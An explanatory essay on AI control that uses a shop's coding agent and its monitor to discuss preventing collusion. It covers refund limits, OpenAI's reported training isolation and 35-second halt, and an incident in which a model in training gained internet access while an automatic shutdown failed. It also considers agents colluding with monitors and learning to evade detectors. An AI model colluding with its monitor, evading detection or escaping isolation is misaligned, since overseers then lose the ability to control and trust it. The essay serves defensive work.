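The shop's bank could refuse to send a refund to any card other than the one that paid. The agent and monitor then could not send refunds to the wrong account, even if they coordinated perfectly. The bank's rule has to be stored outside the files that the agent can change, and it would also prevent honest customers who have closed their cards from getting refunds on new ones.

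American election law now treats political parties this way. Parties may coordinate with their candidates, but the limit on donations to parties restricts the value of that coordination without anyone having to detect it.

In October 2026, after a series of incidents, OpenAI said that it would no longer let its most capable models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November it published its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in detail.

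According to that account, OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone (training models to behave as their developers intend) to prevent harm during research. It therefore surrounds models with several barriers, so that one can fail without letting a model out. It also has its strongest models try to get through these barriers, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

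The company can also halt research jobs from one place. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself goes down. The halt works on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each of their programs.

Monitors need to be able to stop an agent quickly, as an incident on 20 September 2026 showed. A model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have stopped the job but failed. Designers therefore have to test shutdown mechanisms regularly.

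If flawed software cost the shop $5,000 an hour, the further loss would be about $49 if halting it took 35 seconds and $12,500 if it took two and a half hours. A halt can't recover the money lost before anyone noticed, or customers' card numbers once they have leaked.

Isolation also makes a model less useful. An agent without live internet access can't look up a bank's latest technical instructions unless someone has saved a copy. When OpenAI's staff start using a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The company calls this a major change in risk and relies more on alignment and monitoring from then on. The shop will reach the same point when it starts using the new payment software, but it can begin with a few customers and small payments.

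| Restriction | Mainly blocks | Leaves open | Main cost | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct messages | Questions and haggling | Code, comments, verdicts | Slower teamwork | Price-fixers' phone calls |
| Content rules | Remarks nobody needs | Choices within the code | Lost explanations and warnings | Container shipping |
| Fixed format | Detailed advice from the monitor | The code and false approvals | Slower corrections | FCC bid menus |
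| Hidden monitor, late answers | Choosing a partner, retaliation | Matching guesses | Work built on rejected code | Hidden bidders' names |
| Judging purpose or effect | Harm that tests or audits can find | Harm that is hard to measure | Computing power, engineers' time | Maine's redbox rule |
| Rewards for reporting | Trust between the pair | Coordination neither recognises | False reports | Cartel leniency |
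| Less similar models | Shared habits and blind spots | Shared aims and knowledge | Possibly a weaker monitor | Free Mobile's entry |
| Limits on power | Large losses | Harm within the limits | Less useful software | Caps on gifts to parties |

### Blame, copies and adaptation

Idowu and colleagues identify several problems, including attribution, that regulators of human markets face less often or in a milder form. Cartel investigators can trace a decision to particular people, but it is extremely difficult to determine which part of a model, or which episode in its training, produced a harmful result. If the shop can't tell whether the agent misled the monitor or the monitor chose to help, it doesn't know which to penalize. It can still withdraw both, and a limit on refunds works without assigning blame.

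Someone can also copy a model, reset it or change it slightly, so a penalty for "Model A" may have no effect on "Model A.1". This is a serious problem in an online market where outsiders bring their own agents and want to escape a bad record. The shop runs both of its models, so it can keep track of the versions itself. Resetting the agent may even help the shop, because this erases any understanding that the agent has built up with the monitor and kept in its memory.

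Telling collusion from cooperation is harder for the shop. Its agent should write code that the monitor will approve, and the monitor should approve most of it, so frequent agreement doesn't show that they are colluding. Idowu and colleagues suggest comparing behaviour with a baseline for that kind of work. Over ten weeks, the engineers could review 500 randomly chosen changes without seeing the monitor's verdicts. If they rejected 30 and the monitor had rejected only 10 of the same changes, the monitor would be too lenient. The comparison wouldn't show whether the monitor was helping the agent or making the same mistakes as the agent, but the shop would have good reason to replace it either way.

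Agents may also adapt to whatever the shop penalizes. If developers train an agent using a detector's verdicts, it may learn to avoid detection without behaving any better. Firms adapt too, but Idowu and colleagues expect AI agents to adapt within hours or minutes, while regulators take years. The shop can change its rules faster than a regulator can, and it can keep some tests out of training so the agent doesn't learn from them. Limits on what the models can do are less vulnerable to this adaptation because they don't depend on detecting anything.

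The restrictions can also interfere with each other. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication may prevent agents from reporting collusion. For example, a monitor that can only choose from a form with ten reasons for rejecting a change can't report that the agent seems to be trying to influence it. The shop can fix that by adding an eleventh option that calls an engineer, as long as the agent never learns that the monitor has used it.
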